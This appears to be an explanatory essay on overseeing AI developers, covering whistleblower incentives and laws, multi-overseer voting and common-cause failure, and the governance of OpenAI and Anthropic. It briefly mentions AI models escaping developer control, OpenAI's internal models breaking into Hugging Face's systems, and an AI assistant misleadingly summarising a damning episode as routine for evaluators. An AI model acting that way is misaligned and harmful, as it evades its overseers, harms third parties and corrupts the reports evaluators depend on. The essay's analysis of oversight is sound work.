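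Leaking is passing on confidential information without permission, for any reason. An engineer who sends a journalist confidential test results that reveal a danger is both leaking and blowing the whistle, while one who tells a friend at a rival company the release date is only leaking. Dissent is objecting to a decision, and it may reveal nothing new because the people involved may already know the facts. Resignation removes a critic, and if the person leaves quietly, nobody outside learns why.

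### The insider's choice

An insider who is thinking of reporting has to guess whether anyone will believe them, whether anything will change and what it will cost them. Let q be the chance that a report leads to the change they want, V the amount of their own money they would give up for that change, R the reward they can expect and L the loss they can expect from retaliation. Reporting is worthwhile for them if

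qV + R ≥ L.

Suppose an engineer has an 80 percent chance of suffering retaliation that would cost $200,000, so the expected loss L is $160,000. The engineer would give up $200,000 to see the danger fixed but thinks a report has only a 20 percent chance of getting it fixed, so qV is $40,000, and the engineer stays silent. An expected reward of $120,000 would be enough to change this decision, as would legal protection that cut the expected loss to $40,000 or a regulator so responsive that the engineer was 80 percent sure of success.

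People differ widely in how much they will sacrifice for a principle. But even someone willing to sacrifice a lot may wait if colleagues also know about the danger, because whoever speaks up bears the whole loss while everyone else gets the benefit.

### Who exposed corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought it to light, and sometimes reached a different answer from the press. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they named the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the Enron whistleblower.

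In about 30 percent of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 percent of the remaining 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each. Auditors exposed about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent, although detecting such problems was much closer to their jobs. The study can't include frauds that nobody discovered or that a company's own controls stopped early.

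Auditors had good reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Dyck and colleagues found no clear sign that the auditors who exposed fraud won enough new clients to replace the ones they lost. Journalists, by contrast, tended to get better jobs after exposing a fraud.

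In 2002 a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protected employees who blow the whistle. One study found that the auditors' share of detected frauds then rose from 6 to 24 percent, but it found no evidence that the protection for employees had any effect. The study's data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work. Auditors had also just seen Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapse, and fear of the same fate may have influenced them more than the new standard did.

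### What retaliation costs

More than a third of the employees who exposed these frauds hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names became public, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a much larger sample, drawn from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. More than a third of employees in these suits said the company had fired them, and about 16 percent reported harassment. Only 21 percent described no retaliation. Companies opened an internal investigation in 6 percent of cases. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and a person suing a company has a reason to describe it unfavourably.

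The long-term damage seems to have been smaller than such accounts suggest. Dey and colleagues matched whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6 percent lower, or about $6,500 a year. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for 21 years, ignoring interest. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble.

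However, they inferred each person's income from the typical income of their neighbourhood. Someone who lost half their pay but stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing. The reward is also an average. Fewer than 30 percent of the suits ended in a settlement, so most whistleblowers probably received little or nothing. Three people in Dyck and colleagues' sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

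Anyone deciding whether to report has to consider that the result could be much worse than average. People who expected ruin may have stayed silent, in which case neither study would have included them.

### Do rewards breed false claims?

Dyck and colleagues tested the effect of rewards on whistleblowing by comparing health care with other industries. The American government pays for much of the country's health care, so fraud there often qualifies for a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had.

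Critics expect rewards to attract people with a grudge or a weak case. Dey and colleagues also raised this concern in 2019 because only about 30 percent of False Claims Act suits were settled, though that rate doesn't show that rewards are to blame. They tested the concern better in a later paper, using three appeals court rulings that increased what whistleblowers in certain regions could expect to gain.

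Courts in those regions then received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5 percent longer, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. If 28 percent of suits settled before, that share would rise to 28.8 percent. For every 1,000 suits before, there would now be 1,069, and about 308 would settle instead of 280. The 69 extra suits would therefore bring 28 extra settlements, a rate of about 40 percent, compared with 28 percent before. If the rise was 3 percentage points, the rate would be higher still.

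Settlements are an imperfect measure of merit, though. One of the rulings gave whistleblowers more bargaining power, so companies may have settled more weak cases too. The paper also notes that this ruling could have led the Justice Department to join more suits to prevent collusive settlements. But the department would have had little reason to spend a third longer on each investigation if most of the extra claims had been without merit.

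Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in health care than in other industries. Rewards may also prevent fraud. According to Chicago Booth, a business school, the economist Lee estimates that state laws modelled on the False Claims Act reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent.

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* sets out when rewarding whistleblowers should work. If retaliation is severe, both the rewards and the penalties for lying have to be larger. Courts also have to be good at telling true reports from false ones. They can do this fairly well when the report is about a false invoice, but a warning that an AI model might escape its developer's control is harder to judge, because it is a prediction and could be reasonable even if nothing happens.

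If whistleblowers are paid only a share of recovered money, they also get nothing for warning about a danger when no law has been broken. California's main AI safety law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the state paid a whistleblower 15 to 30 percent of such a fine, the reward would be at most $300,000, much less than some AI researchers could lose by speaking out.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

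When Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to disparage it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. Nobody was offering him a reward, and the equity was worth about 14 times the reward that a typical False Claims Act whistleblower could expect.

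After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI backed down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been there. But employees who signed could not have known that OpenAI would back down. A threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out, as the Colombian mayors' resignations showed in a much more violent setting.

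In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

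### One warning under four sets of rules

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which protects some AI whistleblowers. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

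| | SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Defence-bill amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected people | All employees for breaches of law; only certain safety staff for other dangers; no contractors | Employees, contractors and others with a working link, plus relatives | Employees; possibly not contracted evaluators | Employees and contractors |
| Subject | Breaches of law; catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Nearly the same as the Act |
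| Threshold | Reasonable cause; for catastrophic risks, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief; a "substantial and specific" danger | The same as the Act |
| Channel | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers or responsible colleagues | Employer or authorities; the public in some cases | Employer or government | Employer or government |
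| Remedy | Damages, court orders and legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 | Varies by country; the employer must justify its actions | Legal claim that a prior arbitration agreement can't block | Similar to the Act |

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had foreseen this a month earlier and warned managers, who ignored the warning, and that OpenAI had broken no law.

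Under SB 53, the engineer would need to be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court may have to decide whether this includes anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. The dangers covered by the law include a model escaping its developer's control, but the engineer would also need reasonable cause to expect the required number of casualties or amount of damage. An accurate prediction that a model would break into one company's systems might not qualify.

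In an EU country, the engineer would have to connect the danger to a breach of the AI Act. This might be possible because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that ignored a credible warning might be breaking that duty, even though no rule specifically forbids a weak test environment. The engineer's position would be much weaker if the developer had assessed the risk properly and reached a different conclusion.

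The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would suit the engineer's case better, because the engineer could report a substantial and specific danger without identifying any violation or predicting a death toll. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for decades, but only for government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. New York's is an exception, so the engineer would have a better claim there today than in California.

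If the engineer worked for an outside evaluator instead, SB 53 would offer no protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Grassley's bill might not protect contracted evaluators either. The defence-bill amendment does cover contractors. Gitau and colleagues also want Grassley's bill to cover reports of breaches of state AI laws.

Neither federal proposal had become law by early December 2026. In June 2025, more than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass Grassley's bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, based on the version it had approved in June and the one the House passed in July. Its announcement does not mention the AI amendment, so it is unclear whether the protections survived.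 A separate draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

### The dispute over California's limits

The most common criticism of SB 53 is that it protects too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine for breaking the law from $10 million to $1 million.

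The opponents on the committee's list are all business and technology groups. This is unusually direct evidence that policy shifted and that industry caused the shift, which are two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It is harder to say whether the public lost, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much broader AI safety bill a year earlier and might have vetoed this one too without the changes.

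LawAI raises more technical objections. The threshold would exclude a danger that threatened 49 lives, and one that threatened hundreds if the deaths came from separate incidents. A cyberattack of any size would not count if a person directed the model to carry it out. The labour commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, about ten minutes' revenue for the smallest company the law classes as a large developer, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

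There is a reasonable case for some of these limits. As LawAI acknowledges, the staff responsible for safety incidents are usually best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. If 1 percent of a developer's 5,000 employees reported a danger each year, the attorney general would receive 50 reports from that company alone, many of them about technical questions that the office has few people to assess. Reports may also describe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, which attackers could use if the information spread.

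These arguments support restricting who receives a report more than restricting who may make one. The attorney general could sort 50 confidential reports by urgency, but would never see a warning that a contractor withheld for lack of protection. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and look for dangerous abilities, so denying contractors protection excludes some of the best-informed people along with the poorly informed.

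SB 53 also helps employees in ways that earlier law did not. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates on the company's response, and brief their boards every quarter. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes the secure channel and the requirement to post employees' rights at work. All employees can also report a breach of the law. Someone who knows that a developer has published a misleading account of its safety practices can therefore tell the attorney general without having to estimate how many people might die.

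### Dismissals with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

The timing of a dismissal doesn't show whether it was retaliation. If 200 people at a company raise safety concerns in a year and the company dismisses 5 percent of all staff for unrelated reasons, about ten of the 200 will lose their jobs without any retaliation. But a company that wanted to punish a critic would probably give an unrelated reason. It can also be unclear whether the employee was fired or spoke up first. Of the named employees in Dyck and colleagues' study, 29 percent had sued for wrongful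 dismissal, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had been fired for speaking up or had spoken up in revenge for being fired.

SB 53 deals with this partly by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, which makes it more important for companies to record their reasons well. The shift helps only employees whose reports were protected, and an objection to a product launch often isn't.

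### When insiders see no problem, or nobody acts

Whistleblowing depends on someone inside recognising that something is wrong. Before the Challenger disaster, an anonymous hotline would probably have received few calls about the O-rings, because the people who knew most about them thought they had dealt with the problem. AI developers could face the same difficulty if their staff all trust a safety test that doesn't work.

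Suppose 20 people know about a danger and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). If all 20 instead mistakenly believe there is no danger, the chance is zero, and stronger protection or larger rewards for whistleblowers would not change it. An outsider with a different background would be more useful.

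The recipient also has to act on the report. If it acts on only half of the reports it should, the 88 percent falls to 44. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no breach of the law, as LawAI points out, and the state's emergency office, which receives developers' own incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The public may not find out either, because the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, though the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

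A captured office is a worse recipient for a whistleblower's report than a slow one, because it might bury the report or tell the company who sent it. An employee who distrusts the attorney general can go to a "federal authority" instead, but the law doesn't define the term, and LawAI thinks it may not include members of Congress. If the federal body that tests AI were under pressure to keep bad results quiet, an employee could follow the rules and still achieve nothing.

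SB 53 doesn't expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. The EU directive does protect public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time. A similar rule for AI would give insiders a way around a captured agency. But public disclosure could also expose a weakness before the developer had fixed it, so a legislature might reasonably require the employee to leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

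## When several overseers are better than one

A whistleblower can get around a captured agency only if some other body is willing to act on the report. Having several overseers protects the public when one fails, as long as the others don't fail at the same time for the same reason.

### Five overseers with something in common

Suppose five overseers vote on whether to release a model that is in fact unfit, and the majority decides. Each has a 10 percent chance of failing, which here means voting for release. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least three of them fail is

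10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the logic of such votes in 1785, and it also works in reverse. If each overseer had a 60 percent chance of failing, the majority would fail 68 percent of the time, so adding overseers would make things worse.

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or influence makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a common-cause failure that makes all five overseers fail, the majority fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 percent.

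| Number of overseers | Majority fails, independent failures only | Majority fails, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% |

Going from five overseers to nine cuts the risk that a majority fails from 5.8 to 5.1 percent, while halving the chance of the shared cause cuts it to 3.3 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the shared cause also makes each overseer less reliable. But even if each overseer's total chance of failing stays at 10 percent, with half of that due to the shared cause, a majority of the five still fails 5.1 percent of the time.

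People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to the same specification without consulting one another. Each program was very reliable, but across a million tests, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than chance would explain. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different programmers made similar mistakes on them.

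Overseers of AI have more in common than those programmers did. If one foundation or common pool funds all five, none may want to publish a finding that embarrasses whoever controls the money. Members of one profession tend to look for the same dangers. If all five rely on the developer's logs, one missing file misleads them all. An AI assistant that summarises a damning episode as routine will give the same misleading summary to every evaluator who uses it. One person who appoints all five can also choose people who think alike, without corrupting anybody.

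Splitting the appointments helps less than one might expect, because although no single appointer controls a majority any more, there are more appointers who might go wrong. Suppose three appointers choose two, two and one of the five members, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of turning the members it chose. The majority then fails about 4.1 percent of the time instead of 5.8 percent.

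An agency can measure how often its overseers miss the same things by giving them the same planted cases. If two evaluators each miss 10 percent of the cases and their errors are independent, both will miss about one case in 100. If both miss six in 100, the second evaluator catches only four of the ten cases the first one misses, instead of about nine.

### How many votes should a release need?

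Under majority voting, it takes as many mistaken votes to approve an unfit model as to block a fit one. Other voting rules make one of these errors rarer and the other more common. Suppose each of five overseers independently has a 10 percent chance of voting the wrong way, whether the model is fit or unfit.

| Votes needed for release | Unfit model approved | Fit model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
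| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

When any member of a five-person panel can block a release, a developer has to corrupt all five to get a bad model approved. But a rival that wants to keep a good model off the market needs to corrupt only one, and a single member can also hold up the release until the developer grants a favour. From the seventeenth century, any deputy in the Polish-Lithuanian parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers paid deputies to do this, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one parliament passed any laws.

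The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose approving an unfit model does $10 billion of harm, blocking a fit one does $100 million, and half of all models are unfit. The expected harm per decision is then about $43 million under majority rule, $6 million when a release needs four votes, and $20 million under unanimity. No rule in the table helps if something corrupts all five members, since they can then approve an unfit model even when the vote must be unanimous.

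*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) describes another weakness of majority votes. Suppose each of five overseers would give up $100,000 to stop an unfit model but doesn't otherwise mind how they vote. The developer promises each of them $101,000 for a decisive yes vote and $10 for any other yes vote. Each overseer then gains by voting yes, whatever the others do. All five vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays $50 in total. If a release needed all five votes, every yes vote would be decisive and the same scheme would cost $505,000.

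The trick fails if the ballot is secret, because the developer can't tell whom to pay, though secrecy stops the public from holding members to account. It also fails against an overseer who refuses to sign a false certificate even when the signature makes no difference. Such overseers are valuable on a committee because a colleague who cares only about the outcome can tell themselves that their vote didn't matter.

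One compromise would be to let any member delay a release for 30 days but require a majority to block it permanently. A corrupt member could then do only limited damage, and an honest member who noticed a problem would have a month to convince the others.

### Two keys, and two people who each trust the other

The American military applies a rule of unanimity to nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In the control centres for land-based missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

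This makes an unauthorised launch very hard and a refusal easy, as expected from the table. The military reduces the risk of obstruction by allowing other crews to launch the same missiles. Two officers could still collude, which is one reason the military also screens and monitors them. The rule also depends on both people really checking.

On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a bomber for transport. Six carried nuclear warheads, which nobody had intended to move. Several groups should have inspected the missiles on the way from the storage bunker to the aircraft. A member of the flight crew checked only the six under one wing, which had no nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads had left storage. Investigators blamed a decline in standards, and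 each group seems to have assumed that an earlier one had done its job.

Suppose a careful inspector working alone catches 90 percent of dangerous faults. Two equally careful inspectors with independent errors would catch 99 percent. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 70 percent, together they catch 91 percent, so the second inspector adds almost nothing. If each catches only 60 percent, together they catch 84 percent, which is worse than one inspector working alone. Something similar may have happened in Indonesia, where villagers' monitoring made no difference once they expected an auditor.

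A second checker is less likely to relax if they don't know what the first one found, or whether there was a first one. It also helps to give the second checker a different job, such as attacking the model in a new way, because an evaluator who repeats a colleague's test can easily assume the colleague got it right.

### Hong Kong's commission against corruption

In June 1973 Peter Godber, a senior Hong Kong police officer under investigation for unexplained wealth, used his police pass to get through the airport and flew to Britain. The anti-corruption office investigating him was part of the police. After a public outcry the governor, Murray MacLehose, moved the work to a new Independent Commission Against Corruption, which opened in February 1974. The commission was separate from the police and the civil service, and its commissioner answered directly to the governor.

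The commission could arrest suspects, search premises and require officials to explain wealth beyond their salaries. But it needed the attorney general's consent to prosecute bribery, so investigators could not also decide who went to court. Committees that included citizens from outside the government examined its work. One reviewed investigations, and the commission was expected to consult it before closing a case. Staff could drop an inquiry as a favour without falsifying any document, but this consultation made it harder to do so quietly.

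The commission brought Godber back in 1975, and a court jailed him for four years. In October 1977, thousands of police officers protested against the commission's investigations, and some broke into its offices and attacked staff. Within days the governor announced that the commission would not normally pursue offences committed before 1977. The law still allowed such cases, but the officers knew that the governor couldn't run Hong Kong without them.

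The retreat was limited, because the commission could still investigate newer offences. Organised bribe-taking in the police largely disappeared over the following years, and Hong Kong gained a reputation as one of the least corrupt places in Asia. The commission probably deserves much of the credit, though this is a single case and other things changed too. The amnesty may have helped, since officers who had taken bribes could now stop without fear of prison.

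A weakness of this design is that Hong Kong's chief executive, who replaced the governor in 1997, both nominates the commissioner for Beijing to appoint and chooses the members of the outside committees. In 2016 the commission's acting head of operations, Rebecca Li, lost that post while investigators were looking into a payment that the chief executive, Leung Chun-ying, had received from an Australian company. The commissioner said he alone had made the decision and that Li had not met the job's requirements. Leung denied any involvement. Nothing public contradicts them, but every outsider who reviewed the commission's work owed their place to Leung, the man under investigation.

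### Why OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI's board had clearer authority than Hong Kong's commission but kept control for a much shorter time. The company was controlled by a non-profit whose directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

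The staff were in a stronger position than the board because the company was worth little without them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, made the threat easier to carry out by offering jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees also owned shares that they expected to sell soon, in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without Altman. They may also have sincerely preferred him, but their motive made no difference to the board, because a walkout would have been just as ruinous either way.

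The directors also weakened their own position. They gave the public and the staff almost no explanation, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four who had voted for the dismissal, changed sides and signed the letter. Helen Toner, another of the four, later said they had told hardly anyone in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Secrecy let them act, but it left them without allies among the staff or at Microsoft on the first day.

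OpenAI's account of the dispute rests on a review by an outside law firm, which found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The firm also concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner says that Altman withheld information from the board for years and gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are closer than they look, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it.

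The board may have made a poor decision that the staff corrected. But the staff's pressure would have worked equally well against a good decision, which is what matters to anyone relying on the board as a safeguard.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee does so, Altman or someone he designates makes the decision under the company's framework, after advice from an internal group.

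Halting a release might be easier for the committee than dismissing Altman was for the old board, because staff would keep their jobs and their chief executive, and would lose some time and perhaps some money. A walkout over a three-month delay is hard to imagine. But if the delay threatened the company's lead over its rivals, employees and investors would again have a reason to oppose the decision.

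The two boards are also less separate than their names imply, because many directors sit on both. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement offers more protection than earlier plans did, but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Aprill adds that outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works, because the law requires little disclosure.

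### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic designed its governance structure before it had a crisis. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people whose power over the board would grow until they could choose most of its members. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no shares, receive none of the profits and are independent of managers and investors. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the outside lawyers who helped design the trust present it as an attempt to fit corporate governance to a company whose product may become immensely powerful.

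Anthropic set out who would control what in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), then sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) explains the details in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Holder | What the shares control | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No expiry date, but the terms can be amended |
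| The seven co-founders, through one joint share | 50.1% of most other votes, including those for the remaining directors | When fewer than three founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days |
| The public | The other 49.9% | No end date |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters | Depends on the matter |

If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their joint share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Otherwise, according to the filing, ordinary investors generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. This protects Anthropic at least from the votes of the investors who helped to defeat OpenAI's board.

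A single vacancy among its appointees can leave the trust without a board majority. In early October 2026, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust had no majority during those months, although nobody had taken away its right to appoint one.

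Choosing directors is also a slow way to influence a decision. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they disliked a planned release, they would have to persuade their directors or replace them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in the filing that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The trust does seem to get advance notice of some important steps, such as, according to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the trust can also block important decisions, but under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

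Critics have long suspected that those terms favour the shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share sale, argued that the public evidence was consistent with a trust that would lose its powers if it displeased the shareholders. They would not have to use this right, because trustees who knew about it might avoid any confrontation. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker stresses that changes are difficult because several parties would have to agree.

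Both can be right, because agreement among several parties is a strong safeguard if they want different things but a weak one if something moves them all in the same direction. The founders have worked together for years, and they and the employees all own stock in a company that investors were expected to value at about $1.5 trillion. They could unite against a trust that wanted to stop a very profitable model. But the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and many employees joined because they worry about AI, so a shared financial interest doesn't determine how they would vote.

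The trustees could also all fail for the same reason. Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors. Frazier called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In October 2026 the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. People from such different fields are unlikely to share a professional blind spot. But none of the four is best known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees may therefore depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous, which would give them all the same source of information.

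Anthropic's board also has some built-in overlap between the overseers and the overseen. Because the trust controls most seats, stock exchange rules exempt the company from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, Reuters journalists report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two outside directors: the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

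Anthropic says in the filing that it wants to keep some flexibility in case circumstances change. This is reasonable, since a trust that nobody could alter might go wrong and leave no remedy. But people who want to get rid of an inconvenient trust can use the same flexibility. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

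If that test resembled OpenAI's, the trust would have some advantages, because public shareholders couldn't outvote it and its directors could remove the chief executive. But OpenAI's outside directors held no shares either, and their independence didn't protect them. Anthropic's share structure also doesn't stop employees from leaving for a rival. Trustees who expected such a dispute would need a successor the staff would work for, and evidence they could show the staff on the first day.
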